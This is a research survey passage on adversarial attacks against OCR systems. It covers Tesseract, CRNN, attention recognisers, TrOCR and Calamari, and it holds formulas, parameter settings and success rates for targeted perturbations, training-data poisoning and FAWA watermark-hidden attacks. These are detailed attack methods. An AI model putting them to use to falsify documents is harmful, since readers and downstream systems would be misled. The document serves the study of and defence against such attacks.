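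For each word of the review, the procedure lists all the words in the vocabulary within two edits of it. It tries each candidate on its own in the original text and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct answer. If no candidate lowers the score, the procedure leaves the word unchanged. It then applies the chosen replacements one after another, starting with the one that had the largest effect, until the score falls below the attacker's limit. If the replacements run out first, the attack on that text fails.

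Measuring each replacement separately ignores how the words interact. That matters little for a logistic regression on word counts, which adds up a weight for each word and converts the sum to a probability. Song and Shmatikov used such a classifier on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. For IMDB reviews they used a convolutional network, where interactions can matter more, but the procedure still worked.

Pushing the score for the correct answer below 0.1 on Rotten Tomatoes required replacing 30% of the words on average. On IMDB, replacing 1% to 2% was enough to push it below 0.01. The difference in the number of words replaced may be smaller than these percentages suggest if the IMDB reviews are longer. For example, 30% of a 20-word sentence is six words, and 2% of a 200-word review is four.

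They also applied the procedure to posts from four internet newsgroups, on atheism, religion, graphics and space. Here the attacker chose which wrong topic the classifier should assign, and this worked on at least 97.5% of texts for every pair of topics. The share of words they had to replace ranged from 5% (space to graphics) to 34% (religion to space).

These figures come from changing the text directly. For each dataset, Song and Shmatikov then took 250 texts on which the procedure had succeeded and computed adversarial images to make Tesseract output the altered text.

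| Dataset | $c$ | Tesseract output the intended text | L2 distance per changed word | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 25 | 92.0% | 3.04 | accuracy fell from 100% to 5% |
| IMDB | 25 | 88.7% | 3.25 | accuracy fell from 100% to 0% |
| Newsgroups | 30 | 84.8% | 2.56 | 86.3% assigned to the attacker's topic |

The accuracies start at 100% because the sample contained only texts the classifier had labelled correctly. On ordinary test data the two sentiment classifiers reached 78.4% and 90.1%. The sample also left out texts on which the greedy procedure had failed, so the falls to 5% and 0% measure how well the image attack delivers text already known to fool the classifier. On IMDB the classifier was wrong every time, even though Tesseract did not always output the intended text, because text close to the intended version can also mislead a classifier.

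The altered reviews would not fool a person. In one example, "fun" became "junk" and "world's" became "worst", but "of the best of" became the nonsensical "of too mess too". The classifier's score for a positive review fell from 0.91 to 0.07.

### Poisoning training data

Companies and researchers also use OCR to collect text for training other models. An attacker who can replace some of the source images can corrupt what those models learn. Song and Shmatikov trained a sentiment classifier on clean Rotten Tomatoes reviews, then used the greedy procedure to rewrite some of the training reviews so that this classifier would misclassify them with high confidence. They kept the original labels and trained a new classifier on the mixture of clean and rewritten reviews. The rewritten positive reviews contained words typical of negative ones, and the new classifier was less accurate on test data.

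They tested the images separately. For 300 of the rewritten reviews, Tesseract output the intended text with 91.3% accuracy. However, the rewriting replaced 87% of the words on average, compared with 30% in the earlier test with the same limit of 0.1, probably because a classifier is more confident about texts from its own training set. They had to raise $c$ to 200 to handle so many changes. The experiment shows that poisoning through images is possible, but anyone who looked at the extracted text would see that something was wrong.

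### Why the images fail on other systems

Song and Shmatikov's images fooled only the recogniser they were computed for. GOCR and the legacy version of Tesseract, which process one character at a time, were unaffected. The images also failed on OCRopus, even though it uses a recurrent network like Tesseract's, because OCRopus first turns every pixel black or white, which erases almost all of a faint perturbation. The attack survived printing and scanning in one demonstration, but only with a perturbation about five times as large.

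Chen and Xu (2020) report a less complete failure in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*. They attacked a Chinese CTC recogniser with an iterative gradient method that could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the full range. Each of their 158 images showed a sentence, and the attack aimed to make the recogniser read one character as a lookalike with the opposite meaning. The recogniser output the target sentence for 92.4% of the images. When Chen and Xu gave the same images to Tesseract, it output a wrong string for 84.2% and the target for 19.6%.

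How well an attack transfers therefore depends on the attacker's goal. Two recognisers of the same script must rely on some of the same stroke features, and damaging those features can make both fail. Making a recogniser output one particular string depends much more on the weights and preprocessing of that system. Chen and Xu's much larger perturbation probably also helped their attack transfer, since rescaling and normalisation remove faint changes first.

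### The Adaptive Attack: learning the weights

The best value of the constant $c$ depends on the word, the font and the target. Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, showed how much work it takes to choose it. They attacked CRNN, the CTC recogniser described earlier, on three standard sets of photographed words. The target for each image was a common word of the same length, whether or not it looked similar. In one example, the recogniser reads "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS", which has a different letter in every position.

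They multiply the distance by a constant $\lambda$ instead of multiplying the loss by $c$, so $\lambda=1/c$. The table shows the results on two of the datasets, ICDAR 2013 and IIIT5K. An attack succeeds if the recogniser outputs the target word. For fixed values of $\lambda$, the distances and steps are averages over successful attacks only.

| How the attack sets $\lambda$ | ICDAR 2013: success | Distance | Steps | IIIT5K: success | Distance | Steps |
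|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.1 | 99.9% | 3.57 | 1,622 | 99% | 2.90 | 7,128 |
| fixed at 1 | 88.6% | 1.75 | 527 | 95.4% | 1.77 | 3,606 |
| fixed at 10 | 53.4% | 0.44 | 180 | 39.1% | 0.39 | 1,396 |
| binary search, 3 rounds | 100% | 1.64 | 1,532 | 100% | 2.01 | 4,098 |
| binary search, 10 rounds | 100% | 1.58 | 2,139 | 100% | 1.94 | 6,812 |
| Adaptive Attack | 100% | 2.15 | 480 | 99.96% | 2.68 | 682 |

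With a fixed $\lambda$, the attack is either reliable but slow and more visible, or quick and faint but likely to fail. The usual remedy is a binary search, which repeats the whole attack with different values of $\lambda$ until it finds a good one. This works every time here, but each round takes hundreds of steps or more.

Yuan and colleagues instead let gradient descent adjust the weights while it adjusts the image. They borrowed the idea from multi-task learning, in which one model trains on several goals at once and has to balance them. Each goal gets a variable that stands for its uncertainty, and a more uncertain goal counts for less. With $s_1$ for the distance, $s_2$ for the CTC loss and $M$ for the number of columns, the attack minimises

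$$\frac{\|x'-x\|_2^2}{s_1}+\frac{L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x',t')}{s_2}+\log s_1+M\log s_2+\frac{1}{s_2}$$

The logarithms stop gradient descent from shrinking the total just by making $s_1$ and $s_2$ very large, which would require no change to the image.

The formula implies a value of $c$ at every step. Setting the derivatives with respect to $s_1$ and $s_2$ to zero gives the best weights for the current image, and their ratio is

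$$c_{\text{implied}}=\frac{s_1}{s_2}=\frac{M\,\|x'-x\|_2^2}{L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x',t')+1}$$

With 25 columns, a squared distance of 4 and a CTC loss of 9, the implied $c$ is 10. Once the recogniser outputs the target and the loss is close to 0, $c$ is 100. If the squared distance then falls to 1, $c$ drops to 25, so the distance counts for more as the perturbation shrinks. In practice the weights lag behind these values because gradient descent changes them gradually.

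### Why two alignments are enough

The method came from tasks with a single label per input. CTC does not fit that pattern, because the logarithm of its sum over alignments does not split into separate terms for each column. Yuan and colleagues get around this by assuming that only a few alignments of the target have a probability worth counting. For two alignments with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, Jensen's inequality gives

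$$-\log(p_1+p_2)\le-\tfrac12\left(\log p_1+\log p_2\right)-\log 2$$

Each logarithm on the right is of the probability of one alignment. That probability is a product over columns, so its logarithm splits into one term per column, which gives the factor $M$ in the objective. A second inequality then restores the complete CTC loss. The attack therefore still uses every alignment to compute the loss, and the assumption affects only the weights.

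Two alignments is very few, since even "cat" in six columns has 84. Some steps of the derivation are approximations, so the result is better seen as a well-motivated rule than as a proven bound. The case for it is empirical, as Yuan and colleagues report good results with any number of alignments below 50. They used two for their measurements.

They also studied how the alignments change during an attack, using images of several MNIST digits in a row. They inserted, replaced or deleted one digit and examined 100 adversarial images for each operation. Only the part of the alignment near the altered digit moved, and in most cases it settled within 100 steps. The perturbation first appeared along the edges of the digits around the target position and soon resembled the new digit. The remaining steps reduced it to a faint pattern that a person could no longer recognise.

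### How much faster it is

The Adaptive Attack reached the target on over 99.9% of the images in all three datasets. It needed about a third as many steps as a three-round binary search on ICDAR 2013 and a sixth as many on IIIT5K, which is the basis of the claimed three- to sixfold speedup. On the third dataset, Street View Text, the binary search took 2.7 times as many steps.

Its perturbations were larger, by about a third on ICDAR 2013 and IIIT5K and by 8% on Street View Text. An attacker with time to spare therefore does better with the binary search. The faster method is more useful to someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, for instance to train a more robust recogniser.

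The results also help to explain the failures on Tesseract. Song and Shmatikov's $c=20$ corresponds to $\lambda=0.05$, close to the setting that was reliable but slow on CRNN. At that setting, successful attacks on CRNN took an average of at least 1,622 steps on each of the two datasets in the table, whereas the Tesseract experiment allowed only 1,000. With more steps, the attack might have succeeded on some of the words it missed, but the two recognisers differ too much to be sure.

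Song and Shmatikov had thought that only visually similar words were practical targets. The success on photographs shows that this restriction does not apply to CTC recognisers in general. Chen and colleagues later replaced whole words with unrelated ones on white backgrounds too. They again succeeded every time, but the mean squared pixel change was several times as large as for single letters. Similar words are still better targets on a clean page, where a person may notice the noise, or with a recogniser that rejects noisy images, as Tesseract does.

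### Tests on later systems

Tesseract has been updated since 2018, but no published study seems to have repeated the targeted white-box attack on any release of Tesseract 5. Version 5 still used a recurrent network, according to *Tesseract 5.0 OCR Engine Bringing Faster Performance With "Fast Floats"* (Larabel, 2021), and users were discussing the 5.5 series in August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *Regression in 5.5.x versions*).

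The later tests of Tesseract used black-box attacks with easier goals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), flipping a single pixel made version 4.1.1 read about half of 100 four-letter words as some other English word. In *AIRRI* (2026), Salaun, Ayon and colleagues tried to make an unspecified version of Tesseract and EasyOCR, another open-source system, output any wrong text. With their strongest pixel-level attack, the character error rate on the attacked lines was between 4% and 6% when each pixel could change by at most 16/255, and between 43% and 50% when the limit was 64/255. An attacker with access to gradients should need smaller pixel changes to cause as many errors.

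In 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested a defence against a targeted white-box attack on three CTC recognisers, CRNN, Rosetta and STAR-Net. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on 100%, 99.8% and 98.9% of images respectively. All three designs date from 2018 or earlier, so these results provide little evidence about how newer training data might affect the attack. Recent work on targeted attacks has moved to other designs, such as the generative page readers that Sun and colleagues attacked in 2026.

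The exact rates from 2018 therefore apply only to the alpha release, but Tesseract 5 very probably has the same weakness. The attack needs only the weights, which are public, and a loss with usable gradients. In these white-box studies, it produced the target text on the large majority of images for every CTC recogniser.

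## Attacking attention and transformer recognisers

To attack an attention decoder, the attacker uses the decoder's own training loss, which has one term for each character. The CTC loss that Song and Shmatikov used against Tesseract does not apply because an attention decoder has no columns or blank tokens. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already described a related attack on image captioning, in which perturbations make a network write a caption chosen by the attacker.

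### One loss term per character

Let the target $t'$ have $T$ characters, followed by an end token, the symbol that tells the recogniser to stop. The loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x',t')=-\sum_{k=1}^{T+1}\log P(t'_k\mid t'_1,\dots,t'_{k-1},x')$$

Suppose an image shows "cat" and the attacker wants "car". On the clean image, the decoder gives "c" a probability of 0.99, "a" after "c" 0.98, "r" after "ca" 0.02, and the end token after "car" 0.97. The loss is 3.97, of which the "r" contributes 3.91. At first, gradient descent therefore changes the image almost entirely to make the "r" more likely, while the other terms penalise changes that would make the rest of the word less likely.

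To compute each term, the attacker gives the decoder the preceding characters of the target, even if the decoder would not yet output them. With greedy decoding, the attack succeeds once the target character has the highest probability at every position, because the decoder then outputs each character that the attacker assumed as context for the next. Beam search can still return another string with a higher total probability.

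Some changes to a CTC recogniser's alignment leave its output unchanged, because different alignments can collapse to the same string. In a character-level attention decoder, changing any character before the end token always changes the output.

The decoder's dependence on earlier characters can also help the attacker. Turning "horse" into "hoarse" changes every character from the third onwards, but the attacker may have to force only the "a". A decoder that has output "hoa" may then output "rse" by itself, provided it still attends to the right part of the image.

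### The end token

An attacker can use the end token to cut off a word with a single change. If the decoder has output the first three letters of "notwithstanding", the attacker only has to raise the end token's probability above that of "w", and the result is "not". The edit distance is 12, but the attacker has changed one decision. Against a CTC recogniser, the attacker would have to turn the columns of all 12 missing letters into blanks. Edit distance is therefore a poor guide to how hard a target is to reach when attacking an attention decoder.

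An attacker can also lower the end token's probability so that the decoder keeps generating text until it reaches its length limit. According to *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024), this may not be enough, because a decoder that has produced the usual text still tends to stop at the usual place. The paper's attack therefore also makes each token prediction less certain and the tokens more varied.

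### One method for CTC and attention

In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), Xu, Chen and colleagues applied one optimisation method to both kinds of decoder. It uses the same objective as Yuan and colleagues' attack on CRNN, with a binary search for $\lambda$ and whichever loss the decoder needs. At each step, the attack scales the gradient to length 1, moves the image along it with a step size that falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and clips the perturbation to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. For an untargeted attack, it lowers the probability of the true text instead.

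For targeted attacks on attention decoders, the method keeps only the loss terms for characters that differ from the true text and treats the other terms as constant. This is an approximation, because later characters depend on the changed ones, but the results suggest that it does little harm.

Xu and colleagues attacked three CTC recognisers and two attention recognisers, all trained on the same 14.4 million synthetic word images. The main targeted test replaced two characters of each word. The table gives averages over the seven datasets of real photographs, weighted equally.

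| Recogniser | Decoder | Targeted: success | Distance | Steps | Untargeted: success | Distance | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | CTC | 100.0% | 1.24 | 15 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 6 |
| Rosetta | CTC | 99.7% | 1.12 | 27 | 99.9% | 0.28 | 2 |
| STAR-Net | CTC | 99.9% | 1.05 | 23 | 99.9% | 0.54 | 5 |
| RARE | attention | 99.9% | 1.26 | 17 | 100.0% | 0.39 | 3 |
| TRBA | attention | 99.6% | 1.21 | 45 | 99.9% | 0.46 | 4 |

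On the two synthetic datasets, targeted success was at least 99.4% for every model, and untargeted success was at least 92.3%.

Xu and colleagues write that an attack succeeds once the edit distance from the true text is no longer zero, which would be too lenient a rule for a targeted attack. But on most models the targeted attacks took several times as many steps as the untargeted ones, which suggests that they had to produce the exact target string. Kumar and colleagues also report similar rates for the same three CTC designs, which makes the targeted success rates more plausible.

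Neither kind of decoder resisted the attack. The fairest comparison is between STAR-Net and TRBA, which share the same design up to the decoder. Compared with STAR-Net, TRBA, the attention model, took about 15% more distance and twice as many steps to attack with a target, but about 15% less distance without one. Attention may make it slightly harder to force a chosen output and slightly easier to cause an error, but one pair of models is weak evidence, and models with the same kind of decoder differ at least as much. The lowest success rate in the table, 98.2% for untargeted attacks on CRNN, does not indicate robustness, because a successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal and the attacker could have used one instead.

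Neither decoder was clearly better at resisting attacks transferred from another model. Xu and colleagues generated adversarial images on one recogniser and tested them on the other four. Two attention models had the highest and lowest average attack success rates, with RARE the easiest to fool at 20.5% and TRBA the hardest at 10.3%.

They also sent adversarial versions of 800 photographs to Baidu OCR, a commercial service whose weights they did not have.

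| Images computed on | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 26.7% | 22.3% |
| TRBA | 25.1% | 20.9% |

The targeted rates are higher, although exact targets should transfer less often. This is probably because any wrong output counted as a success and the targeted attacks' larger perturbations caused more errors. Xu and colleagues give no error rate for Baidu OCR on the clean photographs, so some of the failures may be ordinary misreadings. The five research models misread about 6% to 36% of the clean images, depending on the model and dataset. Xu and colleagues add that Baidu's character set may differ from that of their models. The experiment shows some transfer to a commercial system but does not measure how much.

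All five recognisers date from 2019 or earlier, and the two attention models use recurrent decoders that write single characters.

### Disrupting TrOCR

TrOCR differs in both respects, since it uses transformers throughout and outputs wordpieces. Lucas Beerens and Desmond Higham attacked it in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They used the smallest version, partly because earlier research suggested that smaller models are generally harder to attack. They tested it on 1,861 lines from IAM, a dataset of English handwriting, and had to rewrite the image preprocessing and the decoding loop because gradients cannot pass through the standard code.

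They compared three untargeted attacks:

- FGSM uses the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all output tokens.
- DeepFool looks at the gap between the scores of the chosen token and the runner-up at each position. It treats the scores as linear functions of the pixels and calculates the smallest change that would close the gap. If the gap is $f$ and its gradient is $w$, that change has length $|f|/\|w\|_2$. The attack then adds up the changes for all positions.
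- The Carlini-Wagner attack measures success by how far each original token still leads its closest rival. A position stops contributing once the original token has lost its lead.

Beerens and Higham scaled each perturbation to 100 sizes, from zero to just under 1% of the image's L2 norm. The Carlini-Wagner attack did the most damage at small sizes. FGSM overtook it only after the character error rate had passed 1, when TrOCR was producing text longer than the original line. DeepFool did the least damage at every size, probably because it is designed to go only just past the point where each token changes.

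FGSM's late advantage comes from its loss. Any wrong token meets the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective, even one that shares most of its letters with the correct token. FGSM keeps lowering the correct token's probability, which also tends to lower the scores of similar tokens.

In one example, a perturbation with 0.1% of the image's norm made TrOCR read "Thetans" as "Rhetau" and "are" as "one". At 1%, the output no longer matched the line, but its words were still somewhat related to one another. At 10%, TrOCR wrote part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /". Only the 10% perturbation was visible. The character error rate was lower at 10% than at 1%, even though the output was plainly worse, because the repeated tokens were short and added fewer characters.

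### Forcing a chosen token

The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on TrOCR minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x')$, with

$$g(x')=\sum_k\max\Big(0,\ \max_{j\ne t'_k}z^k_j(x')-z^k_{t'_k}(x')\Big)$$

Here $z^k_j$ is the score of token $j$ at position $k$. A term is zero once the target token leads at that position.

Beerens demonstrated the attack on a sentence in his own handwriting, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. TrOCR read the clean scan correctly as "A robot may not injure a human being". After an imperceptible change to the scan, it read "may now injure", the attack's target text, which reverses the meaning.

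For their measurements, Beerens and Higham needed targets of similar difficulty for every line. They picked one token position at random, ranked the whole vocabulary by TrOCR's scores at that position, and replaced the token there with the one ranked tenth. The attack succeeded if TrOCR output the resulting text exactly.

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 25.7% of lines, FGSM with the loss computed for the target text on 8.5%, and the third method, Backward Error, on 8.4%. Backward Error treats the scores as linear functions of the pixels and solves for the smallest perturbation that raises the target token's score above the current token's. It takes half of that step and repeats the process five times. Because it compares the target only with the current token, a third token can still score highest.

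The comparison favoured the two weaker methods. Beerens and Higham tried each perturbation from those methods at up to 130 sizes and counted a success if any size worked. They tested each Carlini-Wagner perturbation only at its original size, because scaling it made the attack fail.

Forcing the tenth most likely token is much easier than forcing a sentence of the attacker's choice. Only one token in the line has to change, and the recogniser's ranking determines its replacement, which may be a lookalike or a word fragment of no use to an attacker. A chosen sentence would require several changes at once, often to tokens ranked far below tenth. If each change succeeded independently 25.7% of the time, three would succeed together on fewer than 2% of lines. However, an attacker who only wants to reverse a line's meaning can look for a convenient lookalike, which may rank above tenth.

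The settings probably also lowered the success rate. Beerens and Higham fixed $c$ at 15, allowed at most 50 steps and stopped if the loss had not improved for five steps. With the tanh substitution described earlier, which keeps pixels within range, 50 steps at their step size can move a mid-grey pixel by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a nearly white one by only about 0.0004. A longer attack that searched for the best $c$, as Xu and colleagues searched for $\lambda$, might do considerably better.

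Saving the adversarial image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round away part of the perturbation, which works against the attacker. The successful perturbations were about 0.3% of the image's norm. On a mostly white scan, that changes a typical pixel by about 0.003, while neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart. Beerens and Higham do not report tests on rounded images.

### Control and disruption

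The targeted success rates, 25.7% for transformers and more than 99% for older attention models, come from studies too different to show that transformers are much harder to control. Xu and colleagues attacked photographs of single words and searched for a good setting for each attack. Their perturbations were also larger. If the images had the usual size of 100 by 32 pixels, a distance of 1.2 changes a typical pixel by about 1% of the full range, roughly three times as much as in the TrOCR attack. The goals differ too, since changing two characters of a short word is not comparable to changing one wordpiece in a line of handwriting.

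Comparisons within each study are more reliable, and in both, it was easier to make a model misread text than to make it output a chosen text. For Xu and colleagues' five models, an untargeted attack needed between a quarter and three fifths of the distance that a targeted one needed. On TrOCR, perturbations too faint to see made the output useless on average, but the best targeted attack failed on about three lines in four.

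Enlarging an untargeted perturbation generally raised TrOCR's error rate, at least up to 1% of the image's norm, but enlarging a targeted one generally did not help, because the extra change disturbed tokens that had to stay the same. An attacker with the model's weights can therefore easily disrupt both attention and transformer recognisers. It is well established that an attacker can control a few characters in the output of the word recognisers of 2020, but nobody has yet measured how reliably an attacker can make TrOCR output a whole chosen sentence.

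### Later tests

Few white-box tests of transformer recognisers have followed. The abstract of Beerens and Higham's study, which *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* accepted in January 2026, still described the vulnerability of OCR as largely unexplored. *When Vision Fails* (2023) also covers TrOCR, but its attack adds visible diacritics to printed text instead of making small changes to pixels.

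In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) tried instead to prove that no attack could succeed. Their method starts from the range of values that each pixel could take within an L-infinity limit $\varepsilon$ and calculates bounds on every later value in the network. If these bounds rule out any change in the output text, the method certifies the image. The table shows the share of correctly read images that they could certify, averaged over six datasets of 200 images each.

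| Recogniser | $\varepsilon=0.001$ | $\varepsilon=0.003$ | $\varepsilon=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC decoder | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% |
| Attention decoder | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% |
| ViTSTR | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% |

ViTSTR is a transformer that predicts all characters at once, so its outputs do not depend on earlier ones. The attention decoder has the lowest share of certified images at every limit, but this does not prove it is the easiest to attack, since an uncertified image may still be safe. The bounds become looser with each step of a recurrent network, and the attention model has two recurrent layers while the CTC model has one. Shao and colleagues could certify few of the attention model's outputs for words of 11 or more letters.

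The guarantees are also narrow. The largest limit in the table is little more than one grey level. The models had only 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as the smallest TrOCR, and Shao and colleagues had trained them on adversarial images.

An attacker may not need the decoder. *I See Dead People* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the image encoder of a captioning model, which, like TrOCR, pairs an image encoder with a transformer decoder. This avoids both the loss for each token and the dependence on earlier tokens. It is uncertain whether the attack can control text to the exact letter, as a bank account number would require, because a caption can be slightly wrong and still serve the attacker.

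## Hiding perturbations in watermarks and lettering styles

The attacks described so far limit the size of a perturbation but let it spread over the whole image. Faint noise that is invisible in a photograph is visible on white paper. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) measures this difference using the standard deviation of each pixel and its eight neighbours. The lower the standard deviation, the more a change to that pixel stands out. It is zero on blank paper, so changes there stand out most.

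An attacker can get around this by changing only something readers expect to see on a page. Many documents carry a watermark, such as "confidential" or a company name, and people are used to reading past it. In 2020, Chen and colleagues introduced the Fast Adversarial Watermark Attack (FAWA), a targeted white-box attack on Calamari designed to keep the whole perturbation inside such a mark.

### How FAWA works

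FAWA first runs an ordinary targeted attack, without a watermark, to find where the watermark should go. It marks every pixel that this attack changed, joins scattered pixels into solid patches, and selects the largest patch, which lies over the text that has to change. It then places a watermark large enough to cover that patch.

In the experiments, the watermark was the word "ecml" in heavy 78-pixel type, tilted by 15 degrees, over text in 32-pixel type. Its starting grey value was 0.682, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The grey fills only the background, so the text stays black and legible. This gives a starting image $x'_0$ and a mask $\Omega$, which is 1 for pixels inside the watermark and 0 elsewhere.

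FAWA then changes the watermark in small steps until the recogniser outputs the target $t'$:

$$g_{i+1}=\mu\,g_i+\frac{\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x'_i,t')}{\|\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x'_i,t')\|_1}$$

$$x'_{i+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x'_i-\alpha\;\Omega\odot\frac{g_{i+1}}{\|g_{i+1}\|_2}\Big)$$

The first formula keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients, each divided by the sum of its absolute values. This use of momentum comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017). It steadies the direction of the attack and helps it escape small local optima in the loss. In the second formula, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the mask cancels every change outside the watermark. Chen and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1, which gives old gradients the same weight as new ones. They set the step size $\alpha$ to 0.05 and the limit $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

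The second formula has a plus sign in the published paper, which would raise the loss for the target text. Dong and colleagues subtract the step in a targeted attack, and FAWA must do the same to work. The published formula also applies the limit to each step separately, but a step of length 0.05 cannot reach a limit of 0.2, so the limit presumably applies to the total change.

A second version of FAWA uses Song and Shmatikov's objective instead of momentum steps. With $\omega_0$ for the values that produce the watermarked starting image, it solves

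$$\min_{\omega}\; c\cdot L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x',t')+\|x'-x'_0\|_2^2,\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(\omega_0+\Omega\odot\omega)+1\big)$$

The tanh keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and the mask again protects everything outside the watermark. (The published formula has the image itself in place of $\omega_0$, which would turn black pixels mid-grey, so it is probably shorthand.)

The last step, which is optional, turns the grey watermark into a coloured one, because black text is easier to read over colour. Many OCR systems convert colour images to grey before reading them, using the formula

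$$\text{grey}=0.299\,R+0.587\,G+0.114\,B$$

FAWA sets red to its maximum and blue to zero, then solves for the green value that produces the target grey. A grey value of 0.682 requires a green value of 0.65, which gives orange, and lighter greys give yellow. After conversion to greyscale, the recogniser receives almost exactly the grey values that the attack computed. The method depends on that conversion, so it may fail on a model that takes colour images directly.

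### Results on Calamari

Chen and colleagues tested FAWA on images of 1,092 words, 1,479 sentences and 97 paragraphs in five fonts. Calamari read all the clean images correctly. For changes to a single letter, the target was a real word one edit away, such as "sort" for "short". For whole-word changes, the target was a random word of the same length, such as "amazon" for "tennis".

Calamari output the target text for every attacked image, with or without a watermark. The table shows how much the momentum version had to change word images, averaged over the five fonts. Perturbation is the mean squared change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

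| Change | No watermark: perturbation | Steps | Watermark: perturbation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter, similar shape | 24.2 | 53 | 7.1 | 16 |
| Replace a letter, different shape | 34.2 | 92 | 9.5 | 34 |
| Insert a letter | 20.3 | 78 | 5.1 | 25 |
| Delete a letter | 14.7 | 49 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Replace the whole word | 108.3 | 266 | 33.5 | 121 |

For letter changes, Chen and colleagues report about 60% less perturbation and 78% fewer steps with a watermark. These figures combine results from the momentum version, which had about 73% less perturbation and 67% fewer steps, and the optimisation version, which had about 44% less perturbation and 88% fewer steps. The momentum version also needed less perturbation than the optimisation version for every font and type of letter change, although the paper's text states the opposite.

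With a watermark, deletions needed the least perturbation in every font. Without one, the exceptions were Georgia, Times and Arial, where insertions needed slightly less perturbation than deletions in the optimisation version. Replacing a whole word under a watermark took about four times as much perturbation as replacing a letter, but less than a third of what the same change needed on white paper.

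Both savings need qualification. The perturbation figures leave out the watermark itself, so they compare changes to an already watermarked page with changes to a clean one. Turning a white pixel to the starting grey changes it by 81 levels, so a watermark covering just 1% of the image would add about 66 to the mean squared change, twice the highest watermark figure in the table. The step counts can't include a full run of the attack that locates the text, because that attack alone takes more steps than the watermark version's total. An attacker who already knows where the word is can skip that attack.

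The watermark helps partly because attacks on a grey background need smaller changes than attacks on white, as described earlier. It also does some of the damage before the attack begins. With a plain watermark and no adversarial changes, Calamari's accuracy fell from 100% to these levels:

| Font | Accuracy with a plain watermark | Share of wrong outputs that were too short |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 6.6% | 65% |
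| Helvetica | 53.1% | 8% |
| Arial | 71.5% | 14% |
| Times | 75.3% | 9% |
| Georgia | 76.8% | 12% |

An untargeted attacker could therefore just stamp a watermark on the page. Courier has the thinnest strokes, and most of the wrong outputs in that font were missing letters. In the attack without a watermark, bold Courier needed more than twice as much perturbation as regular Courier, which also suggests that thin strokes make the font vulnerable.

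Ordinary watermarks affect some newer models much less. *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about watermarked documents. Accuracy fell by up to 36% for InternVL-2.5, but by no more than 7% for Qwen2.5-VL. A model can answer such a question correctly even if it misreads part of the page, so these results are weak evidence about exact transcription.

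The watermark has to cover the target letter for the attack to be reliable. Chen and colleagues repeated the easiest replacements with the watermark moved about 10 pixels to the right, so that it no longer covered the letter. Targeted success fell to between 36% and 45% in four fonts and to 83% in Courier, and the perturbation was about 18 times as large as before. The update formula may account for part of the difficulty. It scales the step to a fixed length before applying the mask, so a badly placed watermark receives only a small share of each step.

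How the attack limits the perturbation also affects how it looks. When Chen and colleagues changed every pixel by the same amount at each step, as an L-infinity attack does, their basic attack needed only 10 or 11 steps. However, the mean squared change was at least five times as large as with steps scaled by the L2 norm, and the background noise was severe.

FAWA can also change longer passages. In one demonstration, coloured watermarks turned a favourable film review into a hostile one through changes such as "funniest" to "scariest" and "best" to "worst". Some of the watermarks contained no adversarial changes and were added only to make the pattern look regular. Chen and colleagues also altered dates, names and quantities in a Chinese paragraph about oil imports. The mean squared change was 735 for this paragraph and 9 for the film review. They attribute the difference to the complexity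 of Chinese characters, though the higher figure may include the watermark itself.

The method can also protect text by producing a watermark that helps the recogniser, if the target is the true text. Such watermarks restored Calamari's accuracy to 100% in all five fonts, after five steps in Courier and one step in each of the others. A company could use one to mark a document "urgent" without causing transcription errors, at least for the recogniser the watermark was designed for.

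These tests used a small recogniser with two convolutional layers and one recurrent layer, but FAWA also works on other models, including ones that don't use CTC. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues used FAWA to test a purification defence and reported targeted success rates of at least 99.8% on two undefended attention recognisers, RARE and TRBA.

### The earlier watermark attack

FAWA's search for the right position solved a problem in Chen and Xu's attack from earlier in 2020, which always put the watermark in the centre of the image, whether or not the character to be changed was there. That attack used similar momentum steps on a Chinese CTC recogniser with 5,989 characters.

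Chen and Xu compared several places to hide the perturbation. The table shows how often the recogniser output the target sentence for the adversarial images before and after strong JPEG compression.

| Where the attack could change pixels | Target reached | After JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the image | 92.4% | 38.6% |
| Inside the shape of a watermark | 60.8% | 46.2% |
| Inside the shape, darkening only | 52.5% | 47.5% |
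| Inside a grey watermark added beforehand | 55.1% | 22.8% |
| On the letters and a thin border around them | 87.3% | 56.3% |

Confining the changes to a central watermark lowered the attack's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Changing the letters and their borders lowered it by only five, probably because this attack could reach every character. It made the text look slightly bolder, like a printing defect, and was also the most successful attack after compression. An attacker who wants to avoid a visible watermark could therefore use this method instead, although Chen and colleagues did not test it in the FAWA experiments.

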